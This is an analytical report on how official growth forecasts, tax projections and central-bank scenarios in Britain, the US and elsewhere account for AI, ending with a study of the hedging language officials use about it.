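By 2031-32, annual growth has been 0.1 percentage points lower for five years, GDP is about £3,800 billion and the government collects 43 percent of it. The lost revenue is therefore 0.001 × 5 × £3,800 billion × 0.43, or about £8 billion. The OBR changes only the growth rate and leaves planned spending unchanged, so the government borrows the difference. Interest on the extra debt helps explain why the official figure is a little higher.

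The OBR expects AI's effect on growth to build up gradually to 0.2 percentage points a year. If growth were 0.2 points a year lower throughout and inflation were unaffected, the government would lose £10 billion in 2029-30 and £18 billion in 2031-32. The chancellor, John Healey, has promised a surplus on the current budget by 2029-30, and the OBR expects him to achieve it with £15 billion to spare. Because AI's effect builds up gradually, less than two thirds of that margin depends on it.

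The OBR calculated in 2025 that productivity growth half a percentage point above its forecast would reduce borrowing by about £50 billion a year by 2030-31, and that growth half a point below it would increase borrowing by about £40 billion. It now forecasts borrowing of £67 billion for that year. An optimistic chancellor could therefore use AI to justify a very large tax cut, which is a good reason for an independent body to set the productivity forecast.

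### Canada, Singapore, India and Japan

These four governments promote AI at least as energetically, but their published growth forecasts contain less about it.

| | Who makes the growth forecast | How AI enters it |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Private-sector economists, whose forecasts the Department of Finance averages | Through whatever each economist assumes |
| Singapore | Ministry of Trade and Industry | Mainly as foreign demand for chips and electronics |
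| India | Finance ministry, in its yearly Economic Survey | No separate figure |
| Japan | Cabinet Office | No separate figure |

Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, included about C$926 million over five years for publicly owned AI computing in his November 2025 budget. The budget uses an average of outside forecasts, which protects it from a minister's optimism but also means that nobody can say what it assumes about AI. The Bank of Canada, by contrast, says that it allows for limited gains from AI.

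Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister and finance minister, made AI a central theme of his February 2026 budget and took the chair of a new national AI council. He also let companies deduct four times what they spend on AI, up to a limit, from their taxable profits. At Singapore's 17 percent tax rate, S$100 of spending on AI saves a company S$68 in tax, compared with S$17 for an ordinary expense. Two days before the budget, the trade ministry had raised its 2026 growth forecast to between 2 and 4 percent, largely because global demand for AI equipment was rising. In Singapore, as in the United States in 2025, AI's measurable contribution to growth has come from building it.

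India's finance ministry has been the most openly worried. Its Economic Survey of January 2026, written by chief economic adviser V. Anantha Nageswaran's team, forecast growth of 6.8 to 7.2 percent for the following financial year. It also put the chance of a global crisis that could be worse than that of 2008 at 10 to 20 percent, with heavily indebted AI investment among the possible triggers. Three days later the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, offered a tax holiday until 2047 to foreign cloud companies that serve the world from Indian data centres. The two positions can be reconciled, since foreign investors would bear much of the loss if the data centres failed.

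Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, wants to raise growth through public and private investment in strategic industries, including AI and semiconductors. At the G20 meeting in August 2026, she also promised to steadily lower the ratio of debt to GDP (Adnkronos, *G20 finance leaders kick off meeting in U.S*, 2026). Faster growth makes that promise much easier to keep, because a larger GDP lowers the ratio. In the Cabinet Office's more optimistic projections, total factor productivity growth returns to rates that Japan achieved in past decades. This is a cautious way to treat a new technology, although Japan may not reach those rates again.

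Katayama is also the minister for financial services, so she both promotes the investment and oversees the regulators who judge its risks. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, similarly sits on the administration's "Super Intelligence Force" and chairs the council of American regulators that watches for threats to the financial system. In Britain, the Treasury finances AI growth zones and joined the Bank of England in its May 2026 warning about frontier models. Ministers with both roles have an incentive to play down risks that would discourage investors. Britain has reduced this problem by giving the growth forecast to the OBR and the assessment of financial risks to the Bank. In the United States, CBO produces independent growth forecasts, but no equally independent body leads the council of regulators.

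### When income moves from wages to profits

Whether more output means more tax, as everything so far assumes, depends on who receives the income, because governments tax wages more heavily than profits. The OBR says that labour income has the highest effective tax rate of anything the British government taxes. OECD economists found in a 2023 working paper that high earners usually pay less tax on dividends and capital gains than on wages.

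If all income is either wages or profits,

revenue = output × [tax rate on profits + wage share × (tax rate on wages − tax rate on profits)].

The table uses invented but plausible rates, 35 percent on wages and 20 percent on profits, and lets AI raise output by 10 percent.

| | Output | Wages | Profits | Tax on wages | Tax on profits | Total tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, wages are 60% of income | 100 | 60 | 40 | 21.0 | 8.0 | 29.0 |
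| After AI, wage share still 60% | 110 | 66 | 44 | 23.1 | 8.8 | 31.9 |
| After AI, wage share 50% | 110 | 55 | 55 | 19.3 | 11.0 | 30.3 |
| After AI, wage share 40% | 110 | 44 | 66 | 15.4 | 13.2 | 28.6 |

If the wage share falls to 50 percent, the government gets less than half of the extra revenue it might have expected. At 40 percent, its revenue falls even though the country is 10 percent richer. It would probably also have to spend more on people who had lost some or all of their wages.

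The OBR's sensitivity estimates suggest that a 1-point fall in Britain's effective tax rate, the share of national income that goes in tax, would cost the government £38 billion in 2031-32. In the example, a ten-point fall in the wage share lowers the effective rate by 1.5 points, which would cost about £57 billion. That is slightly more than the £50 billion the government would gain from half a point of extra productivity growth. A ten-point fall would be very large by historical standards, so this is not a forecast for 2031. But officials who expect AI to transform the economy cannot assume that revenue from faster growth would cover the loss.

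Healey's plans are particularly exposed because around three fifths of the planned reduction in borrowing comes from tax revenue rising as a share of GDP, and the biggest contribution comes from income tax and national insurance, which depend on pay. The OBR already expects real wages to grow slightly more slowly than output per worker by 2030, because companies are rebuilding their profit margins after several years of rising costs. AI could widen the gap between wages and output per worker.

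In the United States the most vulnerable programme is Social Security, the public pension system. Most of its funding comes from a tax on wages, which does not apply to data centre profits. AEI reports that CBO expects the programme's retirement fund to run out in 2032. American tax law also gives employers a reason to prefer machines. A company that hires a clerk for $50,000 a year pays another $3,825 in payroll tax. If it spends $50,000 on servers instead, it pays none, and since 2025 it has been able to deduct the full cost from its taxable profits immediately. Canada widened its immediate deductions for investment in the November 2025 budget. Both governments have good reasons to want more investment, but they are reducing taxes on profits while AI may be reducing revenue from taxes on wages.

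### Proposals and objections

The best-known official treatment of the problem is an IMF staff note of June 2024, *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI*, by Fernanda Brollo, Era Dabla-Norris, Ruud de Mooij and colleagues. They advise governments against a special tax on AI because it would be hard to administer, since nobody has a good way to separate AI from other software, and could slow the productivity gains that would help fund other spending. They suggest that governments instead review tax breaks that favour software and equipment over workers, tax capital gains and other capital income more effectively, and consider an additional tax on unusually high profits. They also recommend more generous unemployment insurance.

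The Economic Survey of January 2025, written by Nageswaran's team at India's finance ministry, warned that if companies replaced workers carelessly, the state might have to tax the resulting profits, as the IMF had suggested. According to the survey, this would leave everyone worse off and hurt growth. The warning was meant to persuade companies to show restraint, but a company with many competitors is unlikely to hold back, because it would lose business to them and its workers would lose their jobs anyway.

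A more practical objection is that capital can move abroad. The OBR warns that revenue from capital taxes depends heavily on share prices and on the behaviour of taxpayers who can more easily leave. A higher British tax on AI profits would also miss most of them, because the biggest AI companies are American. A London law firm that replaced its clerks with an American company's AI model would pay part of their former wages to that company. The British government would lose the income tax on those wages and could tax only whatever extra profit the law firm kept. Countries that use AI without producing it therefore stand to lose the most revenue, and a common minimum tax on large companies' profits would help them only if the American government accepted it.

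Taxes on spending avoid some of these problems. Owners of AI companies can move their profits abroad, but they pay value-added tax on what they buy at home, wherever the income came from. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, economists at the University of Virginia, argue for relying more on such taxes as wages make up less of national income, and for taxing capital directly if AI systems eventually use much of the economy's output. The usual objection is that poorer people spend a larger share of their income, so they would pay proportionately more unless the government compensated them. Rich owners who save most of their profits would also pay little for years.

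The strongest reason for waiting is that the wage share may not fall. If AI mainly makes workers more productive, their pay will rise with output, as it did after many earlier inventions, and governments that had already raised taxes on investment would have discouraged investment unnecessarily. This is a fair reason to postpone new taxes, but a weaker defence of new tax breaks, such as Singapore's and India's, which reduce revenue whether or not the wage share falls.

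### What the G7 and G20 have agreed

In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, commissioned an expert report on AI. A panel led by Ignazio Visco, a former governor of the Bank of Italy, delivered it that December. The report covered growth, jobs and the financial system, but its advice was not binding on governments.

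Since then the G7 has concentrated on security. In September 2025 its group of cybersecurity officials published a statement on AI and cyber risk that set no new rules. In May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, ministers promised to share information about such systems. They discussed advanced AI models again on 31 August, according to Adnkronos. In October Katayama said the G7 would hold tabletop exercises on AI risks in finance, in which officials talk through an imagined emergency. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reports that no date had been announced.

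The G20, which also includes China, India, Russia and Brazil, took longer to say anything about AI and growth. Under South Africa's presidency in 2025, members "welcomed" notes on global economic risks and natural disasters, but only "noted" (acknowledged receiving) the presidency's paper on AI, productivity and migration, according to the G20's *Chair's Summary* (2025).

A year later, under the American presidency, the ministers and governors went much further. In their 1 September statement from Asheville, North Carolina (G20, 2026), they called AI a general-purpose technology that could have "profound effects on the global economy" and said that economies which embrace it responsibly "will likely set the pace of global growth". China objected to four paragraphs of the statement, none of them about AI, so the United States and China both accepted the text on AI.

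The ministers welcomed investment in AI and recognized its financial risks in the same sentence. The day before, Bailey (2026), who chairs the Financial Stability Board and leads the Bank of England, had warned them in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* that markets could still suffer a disorderly fall. The ministers' statement includes one line supporting the board's forthcoming paper on responsible use of AI.

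The passage with the most economic content is about interest rates. The G20 agreed that central banks will try to "rigorously distinguish" growth in what an economy can produce from shifts in demand. Bessent could accept this sentence because it allows that AI may expand capacity, and officials worried about inflation could accept it because it means central banks should try not to mistake a spending boom for a gain in capacity. The Fed raised rates two weeks later, which the text did not rule out.

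Russia's finance minister, Anton Siluanov, said that the G20 countries had agreed to exchange information on how they use AI, according to Govorit Moskva's *Антон Силуанов сообщил о договорённостях стран G20 обмениваться данными по ИИ*. The published statement contains no such commitment, so any agreement was presumably informal.

The ministers asked the OECD for an interim report by the end of 2026 on how tax systems affect business dynamism, meaning how readily companies start, grow and close. They did not ask what would happen to their revenue if wages became a smaller share of income.

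## How much progress in AI the official scenarios assume

Official forecasts of productivity, jobs and tax revenue all depend on how capable AI will become, but officials rarely state what they assume about that. They write scenarios to consider faster progress than their forecasts allow for. Since December 2023, the IMF, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas and two members of the Fed's Board of Governors have published at least seven sets of scenarios. Several include AI that can do most human work, and one includes human extinction. Officials have seldom attached a growth rate, an unemployment rate or a date to transformative AI, so their scenarios are hard to compare with what AI researchers expect.

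### Scenarios from 2023 to 2025

The earliest set of scenarios appeared in the IMF's magazine, *Finance & Development*. In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (2023), University of Virginia economist Anton Korinek warned that AI might be on course to surpass human intelligence. He uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that can perform every task a human brain can.

Korinek summarized his scenarios in *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), a set of slides for the Joint Vienna Institute, which trains economic officials. Under "business as usual", AI raises productivity about as much as the internet did. In the other two scenarios, AI reaches AGI, either gradually over two decades or within three to five years (between late 2027 and late 2029). He gave each of these paths a probability of more than 10 percent.

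How workers fare depends on what he calls a race between automation and capital accumulation. Automation takes tasks away from people, which reduces demand for their work. But as firms accumulate machines, buildings and software, the tasks that only people can do become more valuable, which raises wages. Once AI can do every task, accumulation no longer raises wages this way. If an AI agent does a clerk's daily work for $20, no firm will pay a clerk more than $20 a day. Output then grows faster than before while "labor loses the race".

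*Hypothetical Scenarios for the Future* (Barr, 2025), a February speech by the Fed's then vice chair for supervision, describes two scenarios. In the incremental scenario, generative AI helps people do their existing work better. Customer service, programming and medical diagnosis improve, and the economy grows faster. In the transformative scenario, AI directs scientific research, finds cures for genetic diseases, runs robotic factories and speeds up work on fusion power and quantum computers, which then make AI more powerful.

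This was a bold picture for a bank supervisor in early 2025, but Barr said little about its economics. He expected some jobs to disappear and the nature of work to change radically, but he didn't estimate how fast output would grow, how many people would lose their jobs or when this might happen. He called the transformative scenario more speculative, though he expected elements of both scenarios to come true at different speeds.

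*Advances in AI Will Boost Productivity, Living Standards over Time*, a June 2025 article by Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr of the Dallas Fed, shows several scenarios for American income per person on one chart. In the moderate scenario, AI adds a few tenths of a percentage point to annual growth for a decade. In the two extreme scenarios, machines surpass human intelligence, and either income grows ever faster or humanity dies out and income falls to zero. Wynne and Derr saw little evidence for either extreme. Barr later cited their article when he said that predictions "range from the utopian to the apocalyptic".

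### Scenarios from 2026

Barr discussed scenarios again in February 2026, in the speech where he doubted that AI would justify lower interest rates. This time he gave three, described mainly by their effect on jobs.

In Barr's gradual scenario, AI spreads like earlier general-purpose technologies, perhaps a bit faster. Productivity grows at least as fast as it did in the late 1990s and early 2000s, unemployment rises a little for a time, and real wages increase. John Williams puts productivity growth in that period at around 3 percent a year, about twice the usual rate. So even this mild scenario adds about 1½ points a year, nearly twice the top of the IMF's range for the world. In a footnote, however, Barr warned that AI might only replace the fading effects of earlier inventions, which would leave productivity growth near its historical trend.

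In the "jobless boom", AI capabilities grow exponentially and firms adopt them extremely fast. AI agents replace many professional and service workers, while robots and self-driving vehicles take over much of manufacturing and transport. New companies with few staff replace older ones. People keep working in a few manual or highly skilled trades and in roles where customers prefer a human. Layoffs soar, and a large share of the population becomes "essentially unemployable". Barr called the resulting growth "unprecedented" but gave no figure for it.

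In the remaining scenario, AI stalls because developers run out of training data, electricity or capital. It ends up like email or search engines, which everyone uses but which changed rather little on their own. The boost to productivity is modest and fades. The main danger is then to finance rather than jobs, as it was after American railroads were overbuilt in the nineteenth century.

Barr judged that the evidence so far fitted the gradual scenario best. He relied mostly on surveys of adoption and studies of employment. For capability, his footnotes include METR's older estimate, from March 2025, that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months. That is exponential growth, so one of the two conditions for the jobless boom was arguably already met. The other condition, on adoption, was not, since only 17 percent of American businesses reported using AI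 in December 2025.

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* (2026) forecast world growth of 3.1 percent in 2026 and 3.2 percent in 2027, and treated AI mainly as a risk to financial markets. It warned that investors might lower their expectations of AI profits even if productivity improved, because competition could reduce AI companies' margins. Investment would then fall and share prices could drop abruptly. On the same day, the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said that macroeconomic data did not yet show AI's effects, according to IANS's *AI boom yet to lift global productivity* (2026). By July the IMF thought the risks were more balanced, and its *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) credited demand from the AI boom with lifting the economies of countries that supply the technology. The largest gain from AI that the IMF has quantified in these reports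 is still January's estimate of an extra 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points of yearly growth.

The other April document, *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), came out of a workshop that the IMF held in December 2025 with Korinek's research group. About 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts, including people from the Fed and Google DeepMind, spent a day working through two scenarios. Both assume that AI reaches the level of human experts within five years and could do most mental and physical tasks by the early 2030s. The organizers took this timetable from the heads of leading AI companies, knowing it was much faster than the median economic forecast.

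The two futures differ only in how quickly societies adopt the technology. Under "baseline diffusion", licensing rules, job protection, public hostility and infrastructure shortages slow adoption. Older workers are better protected than younger ones, some discouraged people leave the labour force, and in 2027 investors lose patience with companies that borrowed to build data centres. Under "runaway diffusion", AI agents speed up adoption, robots build more robots, and some firms operate with no employees. The participants expected higher growth in both futures, but the note contains no growth or unemployment rates. "Baseline diffusion" is unrelated to the IMF's baseline forecast, which assumes no such AI.

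Kevin Warsh presented the most recent scenarios on 16 November, in *Opening remarks by Chairman Warsh* (2026), at the San Francisco conference of the Fed's task force on productivity and jobs. The task force's leaders are the investor Marc Andreessen, the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma and Charles I. Jones, a Stanford growth economist on leave at Anthropic (Federal Reserve, *Productivity and Jobs*, 2026).

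Fed staff had begun to use simplified economic models to explore what AI might do, and Warsh described three results. In the most favourable, workers and owners of capital share the gains, growth stays above its long-run average, and the country remains close to full employment. In another, growth is also above average, but AI displaces many workers who cannot quickly find other jobs, so unemployment rises above the level consistent with full employment. In the third, AI falls short of expectations. Warsh said that share prices could then fall and unemployment rise, and that the economy would recover "but without the productivity gains" (Inquisitr, *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses*, 2026). He called all three scenarios illustrative (Stan, *Kevin Warsh says Fed staff are modelling AI from boom to slowdown*, 2026) and thought the most accurate one was probably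 one that staff had not drawn (Pringle, *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*, 2026).

### What the scenarios leave unstated

| Source | Scenario | AI capability | Adoption | Growth | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek, 2023, as summarized in 2024 | Business as usual | A tool comparable to the internet | Not stated | Like the internet boom | Not stated |
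| | Gradual AGI | All human mental tasks within 20 years | Not stated | Faster, no figure | Workers lose out, no figure |
| | Rapid AGI | All human mental tasks within 3 to 5 years | Not stated | Faster, no figure | Workers lose out, no figure |
| Barr, February 2025 | Incremental | Improves existing work | Incremental | Faster, no figure | Some displacement, no figure |
| | Transformative | Directs research, runs factories | Not stated | Not stated | Some jobs disappear, no figure |
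| Dallas Fed, June 2025 | Moderate | Not stated | Not stated | A few tenths of a point extra | Not stated |
| | Runaway growth | Surpasses humans | Not stated | Explosive | Not stated |
| | Extinction | Surpasses humans | Not stated | Income falls to zero | Does not apply |
| Barr, February 2026 | Gradual | Keeps improving | A bit faster than past technologies | Productivity growth as in the late 1990s, or higher | Small, temporary rise |
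| | Jobless boom | Grows exponentially | Extremely rapid | "Unprecedented", no figure | Widespread, no figure |
| | Stall | Stops improving much | Possibly wide but shallow | Small boost that fades | Not stated |
| IMF forecasts, January and April 2026 | Upside | Not stated | Faster | 0.1 to 0.8 points extra a year | Not stated |
| | Downside | Not stated | Not stated | Lower | Not stated |
| Barhoumi and colleagues, April 2026 | Baseline diffusion | Human expert level within 5 years | Slow and uneven | Higher, no figure | Displacement, no figure |
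| | Runaway diffusion | Human expert level within 5 years | Rapid and widespread | Much higher, no figure | Broad displacement, no figure |
| Warsh, November 2026 | Shared gains | Not stated | Not stated | Above long-run average | Close to full employment |
| | Displacement | Not stated | Not stated | Above long-run average | Above full-employment level |
| | Disappointment | Falls short of expectations | Not stated | Slowdown, then recovery | "More notable" rise |

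Only Korinek and the IMF workshop gave a date for reaching a particular level of AI capability, and none of the scenarios includes an unemployment rate. Without such numbers, the same words can describe very different futures. Growth "above its long-run average" could mean 2.5 percent or 15 percent, which would require different budgets, interest rates and welfare systems.

Warsh's displacement scenario also leaves open how far unemployment would rise. It could mean a rise from 4 percent to 5, or to about 14 if AI eliminated a fifth of American jobs over five years and half of the people who lost them had found other work by the end. A rate of 14 percent would be close to that of April 2020, the worst month of the pandemic. Unemployment fell below 10 percent within four months in 2020, but here it could stay high for years.

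The Fed's scenarios have also become milder. In February 2026 Barr wrote of people nobody would employ, whereas in November Warsh spoke of "substantial labor market disruption". As chairman, Warsh has more reason than Barr, a governor, to avoid alarming words, but AI was considerably more capable by November.

### From growth rates to doubling times

Growth rates sound alike, so it helps to convert them into the time an economy takes to double:

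doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + growth rate), or roughly 70 ÷ the growth rate in percent.

| Growth a year | What it represents | Years to double | Size after 35 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Roughly normal growth in the United States | 35 | 2 |
| 2.8% | The same plus the top of the IMF's range | 25 | 2.6 |
| 10% | An illustration of transformative AI | 7 | 28 |

If annual growth rose from 2 to 2.8 percent, the economy would double in size ten years sooner. At 10 percent, it would double almost five times in the time it now takes to double once. The IMF's most favourable figure covers less than one of the eight percentage points between normal growth and 10 percent. China grew at close to 10 percent a year for about three decades after 1980, but largely by adopting technology that richer countries already had. No country at the technological frontier has come near that pace for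 long.

AI could be transformative even at lower growth rates, as Britain's industrial revolution was. An economy in which AI did half of today's work might grow by 4 or 5 percent a year for a couple of decades. That is much slower than the Dallas Fed's runaway path but faster than any official forecast.

### How fast AI has been improving

Warsh said at Jackson Hole that AI progress had been "faster even than its evangelists predicted", which is nearly right, but he did not say what would follow if the next two years brought as much again. The most systematic check so far is Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), which scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders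 of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had expected AI to solve 32 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of the year. By September it had solved 94 percent.

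The organizers of the IMF's workshop treated the timetable of the AI companies' leaders as an extreme case, chosen to prepare for surprises. In Todd's scoring, those leaders made the most accurate forecasts, and the median forecasters whom institutions normally rely on did much worse. The scoring covers only eighteen months, and executives who predict expert-level AI in five years have a commercial interest in doing so. But their timetable was at least as well supported in late 2026 as the slower ones in official forecasts.

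In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In July, the Bank of England cited a doubling time of four months for the length of task AI can complete. At that rate, the length would grow eightfold in a year. If twice the speed halves the doubling time to two months, it would grow 64-fold.

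METR thinks most of the acceleration probably comes from AI helping with the research itself. This is a single-industry version of Barr's transformative scenario, in which AI improves its own computing and becomes a more powerful tool. It is also what Warsh and the ECB's Philip Lane mean when they talk about AI changing the speed of invention.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23 percent in March. Results ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, well within the IMF workshop's five years.

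The OpenAI figures also show why such abilities may take time to spread. The median researcher there used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a 250-day working year. Few employers would spend that much on one employee. Prices can fall quickly, though. Barhoumi and colleagues report that the price of using certain frontier models had dropped by more than 99 percent.

None of this shows that the economy is speeding up. People who expected fast progress in AI have been right so far, but the quick productivity gains that some expected have not appeared. Warsh said in November that productivity growth "hasn't yet broken out definitively and structurally to the upside". Economists who assume slow growth have an argument that holds even if AI keeps improving quickly.

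### Why better AI might raise growth only a little

A construction company may use AI to draw up plans in a minute, but it still has to obtain a permit, pour concrete and wait for it to set. This illustrates Lane's "weakest link" argument, which also explains why each further improvement in AI has a smaller effect than the one before.

Suppose that every product needs a fixed mix of tasks, that AI makes a share s of the work m times as productive, and that workers move freely to the tasks that remain. Then

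output after ÷ output before = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s/m).

| Share of work that AI speeds up | AI makes it 2 times as productive | 10 times | 100 times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +11% | +22% | +25% | +25% |
| 50% | +33% | +82% | +98% | +100% |
| 90% | +82% | +426% | +817% | +900% |

Barhoumi and colleagues conclude that the share of tasks AI automates is likely to matter more for growth than how well it does each one, because AI that is twice as productive in half of the work adds more to output than AI that is 100 times as productive in a fifth of it.

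The gains shrink because things make up a smaller share of the economy as they get cheaper. If AI does half of the work, a tenfold improvement raises output by 82 percent and leaves that half accounting for only about 9 percent of total costs. A second tenfold improvement then raises output by about 9 percent, and a third by less than 1 percent. Similarly, American farms became vastly more productive in the twentieth century and food became cheap. Farming now makes up about 1 percent of American output, so another leap in harvests would hardly change GDP.

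Konrad Kording and Ioana Marinescu, whose work Barhoumi and colleagues summarize, apply the argument to wages. They divide the economy into an "intelligence" sector, which covers all work people can do remotely, and a physical sector. AI takes over much of the intelligence sector, and the workers it displaces move into physical jobs. Wages rise at first because the economy is more productive, then fall if too many workers share a fixed number of buildings and machines. Output and wages eventually level off. On this account, neither a collapse in wages nor explosive growth is likely unless the structure of the economy changes a great deal.

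The bottleneck argument is the best reason for officials to expect modest growth from impressive AI. It fits what happened in 2025 and 2026, when AI improved rapidly at mathematics and programming but national productivity barely moved. Like Lane's version, however, it gives less than 1 extra point of growth a year only if AI's share of work stays small or grows slowly. If AI made half of all work ten times as productive over ten years, growth would be about 6 points a year higher under the formula. Over forty years, the same change would add about 1.5 points a year.

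The same formula can be used to work out how much AI would have to do for the economy to grow by 10 percent a year. After a decade at that rate, output would be about 2.1 times as large as after a decade of 2 percent growth. Even if AI's work were free, AI would have to do at least 53 percent of all work to produce that much. So in this simple model, very rapid growth requires AI that does most of the work people are now paid for, which is what transformative AI means. The IMF workshop assumed that AI would be technically able to do that by the early 2030s. Under that assumption, few tasks remain that only people can do, and regulation, public resistance, the supply of electricity and the time it takes to build robots slow growth instead.

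The formula's ceiling is too low for two reasons. First, it assumes that people cannot replace expensive tasks with cheap ones, although a family that finds private lessons too expensive may well settle for an AI tutor. If customers and firms can switch to a moderate extent, the limit on output when AI does half the work rises from two to four times today's level. Second, the formula leaves out the possibility that AI will help remove bottlenecks, for instance by designing better robots or faster ways to build power stations.

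Faster research is the harder case to settle. Barhoumi and colleagues cite work by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Korinek on whether AI that improves AI would lead to explosive progress. The answer depends on whether each advance speeds up the next one enough to make up for good ideas becoming harder to find. Suppose that capabilities double in four months and that each later doubling takes 20 percent less time than the one before. The doubling times add up to 20 months (4 ÷ 0.2), at which point capabilities would in theory be infinite. If each doubling instead takes 20 percent longer, AI keeps improving but ever more slowly. In practice, experiments take time and people have to check the results, which would slow progress well before capabilities became infinite. Strong feedback would produce the kind of speedup that METR found, although a rapid increase in spending on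 computing could also explain some of it.

Investors do not appear to expect explosive growth. By the formula for the neutral rate, if they expected 10 percent growth, interest rates after inflation would rise to about 10 percent. Barhoumi and colleagues found limited evidence in current rates that markets were preparing for such growth. That is some evidence that explosive growth is unlikely, because investors lose money when they are wrong. But they may be making the same mistake that superforecasters made about revenue and mathematics. Bond prices also reflect what investors expect of inflation, government debt and central bank policy over the next thirty years, as well as their views on AI.

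## How officials hedge, and why

Seven hedges recur in official remarks about AI. One is to call a scenario illustrative, which lets an official describe human-level AI in detail without predicting it. Central bankers are famous for hedging. In *An Early Retrospective on Monetary Policy in the Powell Era*, a study of Jerome Powell's years as Fed chair (2018–2026), Romer and Romer (2026) repeat the caricature of officials who argue passionately over "may" and "might".

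### Seven kinds of hedge

Most of the examples below come from speeches and testimony, but the example of a vague count comes from the FOMC's April 2026 minutes, in a copy from the research firm TrendMacro (2026).

| Hedge | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Personal-view disclaimer | Daly, 17 February 2026: "the views I express today are my own" | How many colleagues agree |
| Condition | Warsh, 14 July 2026: "if this follows prior trends" | Whether the condition will hold |
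| Historical comparison | Lane, 23 March 2026: "Like electricity or the internet before it" | Which parts of the history will repeat, and how fast |
| Unquantified possibility | Warsh, 28 August 2026: "potentially a new factor of production" | How likely it is, and how large |
| Illustrative scenario | Lane, 6 July 2026: "Under one scenario, AI follows the typical S-shaped pattern" | How likely the scenario is |
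| Vague count | FOMC minutes, April 2026: "Several participants" | How many people, and who |
| Deferral | Warsh, 28 August 2026: "their recommendations will come later" | The answer, and when it will come |

A condition is the most useful of these hedges to listeners, who can at least see whether it is met. A historical comparison tends to imply a timetable rather than state one. Electricity took nearly a century to transform the American economy, while the internet spread through workplaces in about a decade, so an official who mentions both has allowed for almost any timetable.

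Disclaimers are honest but make it hard to tell what a committee thinks. In the St. Louis Fed's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, a 2026 speech, Alberto Musalem gave one and listed colleagues who had recently discussed productivity and monetary policy. The list covers nine of the committee's nineteen seats, counting Musalem, Powell's answers at press conferences and a panel with two other regional presidents. Someone who followed all nine would know a good deal about individual opinions on AI but have no committee position to cite.

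### The FOMC's counting words

The Fed's minutes summarize these individual opinions, using words instead of numbers to show how many officials hold each one. *The FOMC meeting minutes*, by Fed economists Josselyn and Meade (2017), ranks these words from largest to smallest. An earlier Federal Reserve staff note (2015) had taken most of the list from a 2005 article by Deborah Danker and Matthew Luecke.

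Neither note gives numbers for the words, but a reader can work out limits on how many people each word could mean. This requires assuming that nineteen people take part, each word always stands for a larger group than the word below it, and "many" means less than a majority.

| Word | Possible number of people |
|---|---|
| All | 19 |
| All but one | 18 |
| Almost all, or participants "generally" | 17 or somewhat fewer |
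| Most, or a majority | 10 to 16 |
| Many | 6 to 9 |
| Some | 5 to 8 |
| Several | 4 to 7 |
| A few | 3 to 6 |
| A couple, or two | 2 |
| One | 1 |

The phrase "a number of" is not part of this order. According to Josselyn and Meade, it means only more than one person. In December 2025, the policymakers' only recorded remark about AI, that it might be raising productivity without adding to price pressures, came from "a number of participants", who may have been two people or a large majority.

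In April 2026 "several" participants expected higher productivity growth to push inflation down, and "several" expected AI investment to raise costs for many industries. Some participants may have held both views, since AI could raise costs now and lower them later, so the wording doesn't establish an even split. By the limits above, each group had four to seven people, and together they could have included as few as four or as many as fourteen. The drafters sometimes mark an overlap, as when they write "a few of those participants" about housing costs in the same passage, but they did not do so for AI.

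Words like "many" and "most" are more useful for tracking one opinion from meeting to meeting. In June, "many" participants expected demand for AI infrastructure to keep pushing up prices. If the drafters applied the scale consistently, the group worried about AI's effect on costs had grown by two to five people since April. Newsquawk reports that "most" participants in June, meaning at least ten, agreed only that growth above the economy's potential, partly due to AI investment, "could contribute" to more persistent inflation.

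Counting words describe only people who expressed a view, so silence does not imply disagreement. They also cover people without a vote. Josselyn and Meade found that expressions of near-unanimity made up about 30 percent of the counting words in paragraphs about participants, compared with 70 percent or more in paragraphs about voting members. Disagreement over AI therefore appears mainly in the paragraphs least related to the decision.

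Press reports tend to keep the number of officials who held a view but lose its exact wording. Rugaber reported that nearly all officials at the October meeting expected a rate rise in December. According to the minutes, almost all thought further rises "would likely be appropriate", which is an opinion about what the Fed should do and slightly weaker than a forecast of what it will do.

### Warsh in Congress, July 2026

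At a House hearing on 14 July, a congressman asked Warsh about AI's benefits. "There'll be more labor, there'll be more wages, there'll be more compensation," Warsh replied, according to FedScoop. He then said this depended on AI following prior trends, and that this shock was "likely more significant" than earlier ones.

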